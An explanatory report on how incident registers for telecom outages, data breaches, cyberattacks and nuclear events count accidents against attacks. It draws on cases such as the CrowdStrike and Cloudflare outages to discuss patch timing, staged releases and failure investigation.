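One long-running record covers telephone and internet services in the European Union. Operators report serious incidents to a national authority, which sends ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a yearly summary of those above agreed thresholds. ENISA publishes combined figures without naming countries or companies. It measures harm in user-hours, the number of users who lost service multiplied by the outage's length in hours.

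ENISA classifies each incident by its root cause, the event that started it. If a storm brings down a power line and a phone mast stops working when its battery runs out, the root cause is a natural phenomenon.

*Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) reports 188 incidents, the most in any year so far. The table gives the paper's figures by root cause, with percentages and averages calculated from them.

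| Root cause | Incidents | Share of incidents | User-hours lost (millions) | Share of user-hours | Average per incident (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 113 | 60% | 548 | 31% | 4.8 |
| Human error | 35 | 19% | 402 | 23% | 11.5 |
| Natural phenomenon | 25 | 13% | 605 | 35% | 24.2 |
| Malicious action | 15 | 8% | 184 | 11% | 12.3 |

Accidents, including natural events, caused 92% of the incidents and 89% of the lost user-hours. The average attack did about two and a half times as much harm as the average system failure, so counting incidents slightly understates the importance of attacks.

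Hackers seem to have had little to do with these attacks. Arson accounted for 93 million lost user-hours, deliberately cut cables for 61 million and cable theft for 30 million. Those three add up to the full 184 million, so computer intrusions caused little or none of the loss. Better physical security, such as fences, might have prevented some of it.

Other years were different. In 2021, for example, ten denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a service with traffic, caused 55 million lost user-hours. They made up nearly half of the malicious incidents ENISA recorded between 2012 and 2024.

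Faulty software changes and updates caused 29 incidents in 2024. Users lost about 520 million user-hours in them, nearly three times as many as they lost in all attacks combined. The bank engineer's mistyped setting in the earlier example would belong to this group. The table has no separate row for these incidents because ENISA counts some as system failures and others as human errors.

System failures were the most common cause of incidents in every year that ENISA has collected the data, from 2012 to 2024. They account for 65% of the 1,930 incidents in that period, while human error accounts for 20%, natural phenomena for 10% and malicious actions for 6%. National reporting thresholds have changed over the years, mostly downwards, so small shifts between years mean little. But the thresholds are unlikely to explain a gap this wide, and the gap is good evidence that accidents interrupt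 European telecoms much more often than attacks do.

The record is much weaker on attacks that leave the service running. National authorities agreed to concentrate on outages, which made up 178 of the 188 incidents in 2024. Wiretapping would rarely appear, since a spy who wants to listen to calls also wants the network to keep working. Most SIM swapping, in which a criminal gets an operator to move a victim's phone number to the criminal's own phone, would not appear either. The 2024 record also includes only one near miss.

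### How one mistake can dominate a year

The number of user-hours lost measures harm better than the number of incidents, but it varies widely from year to year. *Telecom Security Incidents 2021* (Malatras, Bafoutsou and colleagues, 2022) reports 5,106 million lost user-hours in 2021, up from 841 million the year before. Human error caused less than a quarter of the incidents in 2021 but about 90% of the lost user-hours.

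Most of the jump came from one EU-wide failure of an internet-based communication service, a category that includes apps such as WhatsApp. A new telecoms law had recently brought these services into the reporting system, and it was unclear which country should report a failure that affected all of them. Three countries reported it, each in a different way, and ENISA added the three reports together. Malatras and colleagues warn that this skewed the year's results. They do not name the service, but the roughly six-hour outage of Facebook and WhatsApp that October fits that description.

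Triple counting probably does not explain the whole effect. If the three reports were the same size and made up all the hours lost to human error, counting the failure once would cut the year's total to about 2 billion user-hours, and human error would still account for about three-quarters of that. On this rough assumption, a single mistake caused more lost user-hours than everything else that year combined, including all the attacks.

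The same problem makes it hard to tell whether networks are getting safer. Total losses fell from 3,906 million user-hours in 2023 to 1,743 million in 2024, and Naydenov and colleagues suggest that better outage management and more resilient systems may explain the drop. That is possible, but losses from faulty software changes alone fell by about 2,200 million user-hours, as much as the whole decline. A few bad updates in 2023 could have produced the same pattern without any lasting improvement.

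The share of lost user-hours caused by attacks also roughly doubled between those two years, from 5% to 11%, even though the number of hours lost to attacks fell from 214 million to 184 million. A reader who saw only the percentages could easily conclude that attackers had become more destructive.

### Breaches of personal data

Attackers cause a much larger share of personal data breaches. In Australia, businesses and federal agencies covered by the Privacy Act must notify the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) of any breach that is likely to cause serious harm to the people concerned. The OAIC received a record 1,205 notifications in 2025, of which 716 (59%) involved malicious or criminal activity, according to its *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*.

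IDM's *Data Breach Notifications Hit Record Highs* gives more detail for the second half of that year. Of 670 notifications, 405 concerned attacks and 194 human error. The attacks included 253 cyber incidents, 88 cases of impersonation or similar deception and 34 involving rogue employees. Accidents were therefore a large minority of the notifications. According to OAIC (2026), both notifications and large-scale breaches have continued to rise since then.

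The serious-harm test probably skews breach records towards attacks. A thief who copies a customer list usually plans to sell it or demand a ransom, so harm is likely. If a clerk emails the list to the wrong person, who deletes it, the company may not have to report the breach. An outage that exposes nobody's data is not counted, however long it lasts.

But the test can't be the whole explanation, because public bodies in New South Wales apply the same test and report mostly accidents. The state's Information and Privacy Commission received 87 breach notifications between July and December 2025. Human error contributed to 87% of these breaches and a malicious or criminal attack to 24%, according to the commission's *Mandatory Notification of Data Breach Scheme Data Snapshot* (2026).

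The main difference is probably who reports. The federal scheme covers many private companies, which can pay a ransom and hold valuable financial data. The state scheme covers government departments, councils and universities, whose staff send out a lot of personal information, sometimes to the wrong place.

The way breaches are classified may also affect the figures. When an employee types her password into a fake login page, her employer could reasonably call it human error, an attack or both. Agencies in New South Wales can choose several causes, and did so for 17% of breaches, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The agencies also report the causes themselves, and may not know them. The charts of causes in OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2024* (2025) leave out breaches whose cause was still unknown.

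The number of breaches is again a poor guide to harm. Four university breaches accounted for 519,185 (97%) of the 533,398 people whose data was involved in the New South Wales cases. Human error contributed to two of the four and an attack to the other two. The published figures do not give the size of each breach. If one was much larger than the rest, its cause would determine whether accidents or attacks exposed more people in the state.

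### A record that contains only attacks

ENISA also publishes a yearly report on hostile activity, the *Threat Landscape*. The 2026 edition analyses 8,257 incidents from 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026). Distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers flood a target with traffic at once, made up 51.3% of them, and unauthorised access another 39.5%. These figures can be used to compare kinds of attack but not to compare attacks with accidents, because the data exclude accidental failures such as a worn-out disk.

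ENISA collects these incidents mainly from public sources, and ENISA (2025) describes the nearly 4,900 in its previous edition as "selected and curated". An attack is therefore more likely to be included if someone discusses it publicly. Political activists who take a ministry's website offline usually want publicity, while a company that quietly pays a ransom does not.

The previous edition, which covers the year to June 2025, shows that the number of attacks can be a poor measure of damage. Denial-of-service attacks made up 77% of its incidents, according to ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*. Only 2% of those disrupted a service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA*. That would be about 75 of more than 3,700 attacks. One ransomware attack on a Swedish IT supplier, counted as a single incident, affected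 around 200 municipalities and regional authorities. ENISA regards ransomware as the threat with the greatest impact, even though it is much less common than denial-of-service attacks.

Incidents other than denial-of-service attacks rose from about 1,100 to about 4,000 between the two editions, although the periods they cover share six months. Part of the increase probably came from changes in what ENISA collected and how it sorted the results, though attackers may well have been busier in late 2025 too.

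### How entry rules change the answer

A register's entry rule can make accidents or attacks look more common than they are. Suppose a country has 1,000 computer accidents and 1,000 attacks in a year. Suppose also that 10% of accidents and 1% of attacks cause long outages, while 1% of accidents and 10% of attacks expose data. An outage register would then contain 100 accidents and 10 attacks, and a breach register would contain 10 accidents and 100 attacks. Accidents would make up 91% of the outage register and 9% of the breach register, although accidents and attacks were equally common.

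More generally, if there are $A$ attacks and $C$ accidents, and $p_A$ and $p_C$ are the chances that each kind qualifies for the register, then

$$\text{share of attacks in the register} = \frac{A\,p_A}{A\,p_A + C\,p_C}$$

An analyst has to know how $p_A$ compares with $p_C$ to calculate the true ratio of attacks to accidents from the share. The registers do not show this because they contain no information about incidents that failed to qualify.

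The real registers differ about as much as the invented ones.

| Register | What qualifies | Period | Incidents | Share involving attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU telecoms | Large incidents, nearly all outages | 2024 | 188 | 8% |
| New South Wales public bodies | Data breaches likely to cause serious harm | July–December 2025 | 87 | 24% |
| Australian businesses and federal agencies | Data breaches likely to cause serious harm | 2025 | 1,205 | 59% |
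| EU threat landscape | Hostile activity, mainly from public sources | 2025 | 8,257 | All |

A change in reporting rules can also look like a change in the incidents themselves. ENISA's public database of incidents held only telecoms reports until 2020, when it began to include other sectors. System failures had far outnumbered malicious actions for years, but in 2025 malicious actions overtook them. In *Incident Reporting* (2026), Otmar Lendl of CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency response team, criticises how ENISA presented this shift. He compares it to a health ministry announcing that violence had suddenly replaced accidents as the main reason for emergency treatment, without checking whether hospitals had changed what they reported.

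Lendl thinks the EU's NIS2 directive is probably part of the reason for the change, though the published data cannot confirm it. The directive covers more kinds of organisation than the law it replaced, and countries have brought it into force at different times. He suggests plotting each country's reports by the number of months since it adopted the rules, to separate the effect of the law from any real increase in attacks. He also suspects that countries set very different reporting thresholds, so a small country that reports minor incidents could contribute more reports than a large one that does not. He does not think the figures are fit for making decisions as they stand.

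In Austria's data, voluntary reports are much more likely than compulsory ones to involve malicious activity. This makes sense because a company under attack may want help or want to warn others, but it gains little by telling a national agency about a broken server. A register that relies on voluntary reports will therefore tend to overrepresent attacks.

Belgium's figures show how quickly new reporting duties can raise the number of notifications. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *More attacks, more reporting* (2026) records 635 notifications in 2025, nearly 70% more than in 2024. The centre attributes the rise partly to stricter reporting under NIS2 and DORA (the EU's law for financial firms) and partly to growing hostile activity. It classes 556 of the notifications as cyber incidents. The other 79 are up from only about 20 to 25 in 2024, by a rough calculation, and some of them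 may be accidents that nobody previously had to report.

The same caution will apply in the United States if the CIRCIA rule takes effect as proposed. Its register will contain few accidents because the rule largely excludes them, so the low count will not be evidence that accidents are rare.

### The largest losses

These counts don't show whether accidents or attacks could do the most damage, because one very large event can outweigh thousands of small ones. An attack in 2017 and an accident in 2024 were two of the most expensive computer failures so far, and their estimated costs are similar.

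In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and scrambled their data beyond recovery. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion.

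Both figures are weakly supported. The NotPetya estimate became public when a former White House adviser confirmed it to a journalist, with no detailed calculation for others to check. The shipping company Maersk, one of the best-known victims, put its loss at up to $300 million, so many other organisations must have borne most of the total. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, published its figure within a week of the CrowdStrike outage, before most companies could have known their losses.

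The two estimates also cover different victims. The $10 billion is a worldwide figure, whereas the $5.4 billion leaves out smaller American companies, public bodies and every company based abroad. If large American companies bore less than 54% of the worldwide cost of the CrowdStrike outage, the accident cost more than the attack. Airlines, hospitals and broadcasters in many countries lost service in the outage, so it would be unwise to conclude from these figures that the attack was worse.

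NotPetya is also a mixed case, because some of its $10 billion in damage may have been accidental from the attackers' point of view. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, whose main target was Ukraine. But the software also reached Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, which its makers presumably did not want.

One can reasonably argue that the worst attack would be worse than the worst accident. Technicians could repair the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed, usually without losing data. An attacker who controlled an equally widespread update could have made it erase the data and sent it on the worst possible day. This argument depends on what attackers could do, so records of past incidents can neither support nor refute it.

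### What organisations worry about

Organisations that spend money on cybersecurity worry mostly about attacks. In ENISA's survey of these organisations, *NIS Investments 2025* (2025), the leading concerns for the future were ransomware (55%), supply-chain attacks (47%) and phishing (35%). Denial-of-service attacks had put the most strain on their daily work in the previous year, so respondents evidently considered the severity of attacks as well as their frequency.

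This is only a rough measure of attention. People who answer a survey about cybersecurity are likely to think of hackers, and their colleagues who maintain the servers might answer differently. The percentages also don't show how organisations divide their money between accidents and attacks. That split would be hard to calculate, because backups protect data from both ransomware and disk failures, and a company may pay for testing software changes out of its engineering budget.

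How an organisation should divide its effort between accidents and attacks also depends on what it has to lose. A company that holds valuable personal data has good reason to put attacks first. For a telecoms operator that mainly needs to keep customers connected, the European outage record supports spending heavily on testing software changes before release and on protecting equipment from storms and floods.

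## Security software and fixes that cause outages

Testing software before release prevents accidents, but delaying a security fix can give attackers more time to use a known flaw. Companies face the same tradeoff when they install fixes, since testing each one for a month gives intruders a month to break in, but a company that installs every fix immediately will eventually install a faulty one. Several of the largest recent outages began with security software or with work to fix a security flaw.

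### How long to wait before installing a fix

Programmers call a fix of this kind a patch. If a company waits $t$ days before installing one, its expected loss is roughly

$$L(t) = a\,t\,B + f(t)\,R$$

where $a$ is the chance per day that an attacker breaks in through the flaw, $B$ is the cost of a break-in, $f(t)$ is the chance that the patch has a fault nobody has found by day $t$, and $R$ is the cost of recovering from a faulty patch. The expected cost of attacks grows with every day of waiting. The expected cost of a faulty patch falls as the company tests it and other users report problems.

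Suppose a break-in would cost $2 million and a faulty patch $500,000. The chance of a break-in is 0.1% a day. The patch has a 10% chance of having an undiscovered fault on the day of release, and that chance halves every week. Installing the patch at once has an expected loss of $50,000. Waiting a week costs $14,000 in attacks and $25,000 in faults, or $39,000 in total. Waiting 30 days costs about $63,000, nearly all of it from attacks. A delay of about nine days has the lowest expected loss.

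The table shows how the best delay changes with the attack rate and the failure rate.

| Chance of a break-in per day | 2% of patches faulty | 10% faulty | 20% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 16 days | 32 days | 39 days |
| 0.1% | Install at once | 9 days | 16 days |
| 1% | Install at once | Install at once | Install at once |

Better patches therefore improve security as well as reliability, because customers have less reason to put off installing them.

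Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, proposed a similar comparison and looked for data on how often patches fail. Of 112 patches for flaws listed between 1999 and 2001, software makers later revised or withdrew 20, or 18%. Half of those problems took more than 17 days to be discovered, and one took 500. The paper suggests waiting 10 or 30 days before installing a patch, because discoveries of new faults slowed around those points. The sample is small and old, so the method is more useful today than the suggested delays.

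Beattie and colleagues could not find a general figure for the chance of a break-in, which depends heavily on the site. Nuclear security lacks the same figure, but computer attacks are common enough to give some evidence. In one experiment the paper cites, attackers broke into deliberately vulnerable computers within days.

Attackers also ignore most flaws. The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363. Attackers probably used more than that, but a company that rushed to patch every flaw would take many risks for little benefit. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Assessing Security Vulnerabilities and Applying Patches* (2021) advises organisations to base their patching speed on their exposure and the level of threat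 they face.

Beattie and colleagues admit that waiting also works less well if everyone does it, because somebody has to install a patch before anyone can report that it is faulty.

### CrowdStrike's faulty file

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 began with a file meant to help detect new kinds of attack. The company's security software, Falcon, runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows that controls nearly everything else on the computer. Menn explains in *Congress grills CrowdStrike about multibillion-dollar July outage* that security programs commonly have this access because they need to start before an intruder can shut them down. But a fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer, while a fault in an ordinary program usually stops only that program.

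CrowdStrike updates Falcon by releasing new versions of the software, which go through extensive testing for Microsoft's certification programme, and by sending out small content files that describe attackers' latest methods. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) stresses that these files contain data, not code. The certification tests use the files available at the time, so a later file could make certified software behave in a way that nobody had tested.

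In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a feature for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because the 12 automated test cases, and the first files that CrowdStrike sent to customers, had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the software did not need to read that input.

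One of the entries added on 19 July had a specific criterion in the 21st position. CrowdStrike's automatic checker approved the file because the checker was also written for 21 inputs. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. The code didn't check the length of the list, so it read past the end and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike sent the file to all its customers at once. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* (2024) reports that it was available for only 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it affected about 8.5 million machines, according to Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike Blames Defect in Content Update for Epic IT Crash* (2024). Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed, and on the first day somebody had to talk each user through restarting. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of computers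 were online.

A staged release would probably have prevented most of the damage. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of these machines, about 85,000 would have crashed. The fault appeared soon after the file arrived, so an hour between stages might well have been enough. Even at the highest attack rate in the table, waiting an hour adds only about $830 to the example company's expected loss. A short delay would therefore have been better than none, even given the need for speed.

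The root-cause report lists a remedy for each failure. CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. It now tests every input with specific criteria as well as wildcards, and it tests each new set of criteria before release. It sends new content to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups, with time to look for problems at each stage. Customers can choose when and where to receive it. The company also hired two outside firms to review Falcon's code.

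These are mostly standard precautions. Menn reports that CrowdStrike acknowledged violating well-established practices, and that more than a dozen former employees told the news site Semafor that the company put speed before quality. A CrowdStrike executive told Congress in September 2024 that the company had corrected the problems.

That month, Microsoft said it would develop a way for security software to do much of its work outside the kernel, and would require better testing from companies whose software stayed inside. It did not plan to force any company to move. In June 2025 it announced that security companies would get a private preview of the alternative. It also announced a tool that can send a fix to a computer that will not start.

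### Cloudflare's outages in 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025 it had its worst outage since 2019, caused by a file that its bot-blocking feature uses to tell automated visitors from people. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers had changed the permissions on a database, partly to improve security. The database then produced duplicates that more than doubled the number of entries in the file. The software had room for 200 entries, well above the usual 60 or so, and failed when the file exceeded that limit.

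The database change was gradual, but this did not contain the damage. The system generated a new file every five minutes and sent it rapidly to the whole network, because attackers change tactics quickly. While only part of the database had the new permissions, some files were good and others bad, so the network kept recovering and failing.

Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack because the pattern was unusual for an internal fault and the company's status page, which runs on separate equipment, happened to fail at the same time. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, once they had replaced the file with an earlier version.

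On 5 December another outage affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes. It began with a newly found flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The flaw let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in, and React's developers gave it the maximum severity score of 10, according to TechInformed (2025).

To protect customers who used React, Cloudflare began gradually increasing how much of each web request its filter could inspect. But an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so engineers switched the tool off through a system that changes every server within seconds. This triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for many years (Cloudflare, 2025).

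The testing tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so engineers could probably have switched it off gradually without weakening security much. After the November outage, Cloudflare told customers it would stop single updates from causing widespread failures, but it had not finished that work by 5 December.

### The outages of November 2026

A series of outages in November 2026 raised suspicions that organisations were now patching too fast. AI tools had made flaws much quicker to find. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, The Straits Times reports, citing Reuters. One security executive told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing.

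In the clearest case, the US National Security Agency's (NSA) internal network for classified information failed on 17 November. Four weeks earlier, the NSA, the FBI and CISA had warned organisations about serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. They advised anyone who could not patch immediately to take the affected systems offline, which meant accepting a certain outage to avoid a likely break-in. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some NSA systems had not come back up as expected after patching, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*.

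CBS News reports that AI helped to uncover the flaws, but Matishak (2026) wrote in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw behind the outage.

Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that the NSA outage was the only recent one that anyone had explicitly and publicly tied to AI. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for its disruption. CBS News attributes a nationwide flight stoppage to routine maintenance that overloaded old routers. Rushed patching may have contributed to some of the other failures, but the stated causes do not establish this.

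A fix caused Microsoft's email outage of 12 November. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the company had released the fix in stages over several weeks, starting in July, and saw no problems for more than three months. Microsoft has not described it as a security fix. The fault appeared only when extra traffic reached the servers while about 14% of their capacity was offline. Microsoft's tests had missed the fault because they used different traffic and less powerful machines.

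At the worst point of a global Microsoft outage, more than 80% of the affected type of server in North America had stopped responding, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools as causes.

### Measures that serve both purposes

Staged releases limit how many computers a bad change can reach before somebody notices, whether the change is a mistake or the work of an intruder. If attackers broke into a software company and hid disk-wiping code in an update, the first group of customers would lose their data, but the company could stop the release before it reached the rest. Code that spies on users may cause no visible trouble and pass every stage. In 2020 investigators discovered tampered updates from the software company SolarWinds months after the first went out, and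 up to 18,000 customers had installed them. An attacker who knows the release schedule can also program destructive code to wait until the last stage is over.

The system that releases updates in stages can also fail. In September 2020, a fault in Microsoft's system sent an update meant for an internal test group to every group at once, according to ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage*.

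Dividing a network into separate zones limits damage in a similar way. After the November 2026 outage, Microsoft planned to make its zones smaller so that a failure in one would not overload others, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Barriers between zones can also slow an intruder. Cloudflare has argued that the architecture around a flaw matters more than the speed of the patch. Good barriers give a company more time to test patches, because a break-in through an unpatched flaw does less harm.

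Rollback returns a system to the last version that worked, often before engineers fully understand the fault. It can also remove an intruder's changes if the saved version predates the break-in and the intruder cannot alter it. It does not recover stolen data, and rolling back a security patch reopens the flaw that the patch fixed. Companies also need to practise rollbacks. In the 2020 failure, Microsoft's automatic rollback did not work because the fault had corrupted the data that the rollback relied on. In 2026, Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly reverse a change made months earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

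Backups help after both accidents and attacks, but only if whatever damaged the original cannot also reach the backup. When the American system for pilots' safety notices failed in January 2023, technicians switched to a backup. Fortune's *FAA says computer failure that grounded thousands of flights was caused by* (2023) cites a person familiar with the review, who said the backup tried to read the same damaged data and also failed. An intruder who can reach both copies can encrypt both, so at least one should be offline.

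Practising a full restoration shows whether a backup works, whatever the cause of the loss. Recovery after an attack usually takes longer, because staff must also check that the restored data contains nothing the intruder left behind. Organisations should keep some older copies to recover from both accidents and attacks. Beattie and colleagues give the example of a bad patch that slowly corrupts files for a year before anyone notices, and an intruder could stay hidden for as long.

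CrowdStrike used C++ for the code that crashed its customers' computers. C++ lets a program read past the end of a list unless the programmer adds a check. Attackers can use errors like this to steal data or take control of a computer, although CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that an outside review confirmed they could not exploit this one. Languages such as Rust normally make the check automatically, which removes a common cause of both crashes and break-ins.

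Writing software in a safer language, such as Rust, does not prevent every outage. Part of the Cloudflare software that failed in November 2025 was in Rust. It detected that a file was too large, but it had no way to continue, so it stopped. CrowdStrike's software might also have stopped if it had been written in Rust, and a sudden stop in the kernel can still crash Windows. But Cloudflare's December error was in an older program and did not occur in its Rust replacement.

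Programmers also have to decide what their software does when a check fails. Cloudflare plans to make its software fall back on the last good file or let traffic through without a bot score. The old file is usually the better choice, because it keeps websites running with most of their protection. Letting traffic through unchecked also keeps them running, but an attacker who could make the filter fail would get past it. The electric locks at nuclear plants pose the same problem when the power fails. Cloudflare expects to let customers of some services choose, which is sensible because a bank may prefer to go offline while a news site may prefer to stay up.

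## How each field reports and investigates its failures

Organisations can learn from another's failure only if somebody reports it, finds out why it happened and passes on the lesson. Nuclear power has the most developed system for this. The industry built much of it after two accidents, each of which followed an unheeded warning at another plant. In cyber, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare published detailed accounts of their outages, but they investigated themselves and largely chose what to disclose.

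### Nuclear accidents

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant and let cooling water escape. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. They recognised the mistake after about 20 minutes and closed a backup valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor wanted to warn other plants, but no clear warning reached them.

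In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where a reactor of similar design was running at nearly full power. The operators there made the same mistake. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. INPO analyses events at each plant and warns the others. About every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced staff from other companies reviews each plant. INPO keeps its plant ratings confidential, but chief executives hear how their rivals did, and the industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

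This peer pressure can be slow to work. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. It then told the company's directors that senior management was at fault, and the top executives soon left.

Plants also report serious events to the NRC within hours. They then file a full written account, usually within 60 days, which the NRC normally publishes. The NRC's analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to calculate how close the event came to damaging the core. They call it a precursor if the chance of core damage, given what had already gone wrong, was at least one in a million. This method lets regulators learn from near misses such as the one at Davis-Besse in 1985, which was well above that threshold.

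The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run a reporting system through which countries share lessons from nuclear events. Each country's coordinator chooses events with wider lessons and submits a report on their causes and the repairs. Regulators and operators in participating countries can read the full reports, while the public gets a summary every few years. Because countries choose what to report, the number of reports is a poor measure of how often things go wrong.

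The same two agencies introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990 to inform the public. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island rates 5, while Chernobyl and Fukushima rate 7. The country concerned assigns the rating, which can take time. Japan's regulator first rated Fukushima 4 and took a month to raise it to 7. The scale can cover the theft of a radioactive source, but the IAEA does not intend it for rating deliberate attempts to expose people to radiation.

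A warning also preceded the Chernobyl accident. In 1983 engineers testing a reactor of the same type at Ignalina, in Soviet Lithuania, found that inserting the control rods could briefly raise its power instead of reducing it. The designers knew that other reactors shared this flaw, but they did not make the danger clear to the staff at Chernobyl, where the flaw contributed to the explosion in 1986. In 1989 operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which carries out confidential peer reviews much like INPO's.

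Governments also question one another's reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, first in writing and then at review meetings, where groups discuss them in private. Japan took part in four of these meetings before the Fukushima accident, but its regulator had not made the plant's owner prepare for a large tsunami.

Nuclear safety is less open than its reputation suggests. Much of the detail about failures goes only to operators and regulators, mainly so that people will speak frankly. This reporting system works fairly well because nearly everyone who runs a reactor belongs to it.

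### Stolen nuclear and radioactive material

In December 2013 thieves near Mexico City stole a truck carrying a highly radioactive source from an old hospital machine. They apparently wanted the truck rather than the source. Mexico told the IAEA, which alerted the public because anyone who opened the container was in danger. Police found the source two days later, outside its shielding.

Governments can report such thefts to the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, which also covers smuggling, attempted sales, unauthorised disposal and the discovery of lost sources. Reporting is voluntary, as Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* notes. Participating governments share the details among themselves, and the public gets a short factsheet.

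Countries reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts, according to an IAEA statement reprinted in Environment Africa Magazine (2026). Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 359 of the incidents were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, 68% probably were not, and the motive in the other 24% was unclear. At least 371 of the thefts or attempted thefts were therefore not among those 359, presumably because many thieves, like those in Mexico, wanted a vehicle or scrap metal.

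The IAEA's database is a weak guide to how much material goes missing. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025, and outsiders cannot tell whether the other 111 had no incidents or had some and did not report them. Reports rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to countries reporting older cases.

Brief public figures are also easy to misread. Almost 55% of the thefts happened during transport, and in more than 59% of those cases nobody has recovered the material. That is about 240 of roughly 400 transport thefts, but Environment Africa Magazine took the figures to mean that over 400 thefts remain unresolved. A table of cases with the locations removed would have prevented the mistake without helping thieves.

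The database has a larger gap for power plants. It covers material that has left regulatory control, so a guard force's failure in a mock attack would not appear in it. American plants must report security events to the NRC, but the details are usually secret. IAEA teams that review physical protection give their findings to the host government, which decides whether to release them. Since 2008 the World Institute for Nuclear Security has helped sites share good practice, but it has no equivalent of WANO's regular reviews.

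Investigators can nevertheless publish useful findings about a security failure. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy's inspector general published a report within weeks. It described security equipment that had waited months for repair and guards who had grown used to false alarms, both problems that any other site could check for.

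### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), with members from government and industry. It was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes and other transport accidents. In *What’s Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, Greene (2025), who helped create the board and later served on it, describes its work.

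The board completed three reviews. The first covered a flaw in Log4j, a tool used in a lot of software, although Biden had ordered the board to start with the tampered SolarWinds updates. The second covered Lapsus$, a group of hackers who broke into large companies with simple tricks. The third covered China's theft of American officials' emails from Microsoft in 2023. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and criticised its security culture. Microsoft's chief executive then told staff to put security above other priorities. The board had begun a fourth review, of Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks, when it lost its members.

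All four concerned attackers or a flaw that attackers could use. The board did not examine the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, though its founding order probably allowed it to. The order referred to "significant cyber incidents", and the presidential directive that defines them includes events that jeopardise the availability of computers, even if no attacker was involved. Dmitri Alperovitch, a member of the board, had co-founded CrowdStrike, which may have been an obstacle, but he could have stepped aside, as members with such connections often did.

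In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory boards, including the CSRB, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that the department's memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". In May, senators asked the department to re-establish the board (Senator Warner's office, 2025). By September the administration had appointed no new members, although Greene notes that it had kept the order that established the board.

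The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) still seems to have no members. *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026), written during the outages of November 2026, refers to it in the past tense. Rosenzweig wanted an independent body to explain the failures, because the only explanations came from organisations with an interest in the answer. A revived CSRB might not have provided an independent explanation, given the cases it chose before.

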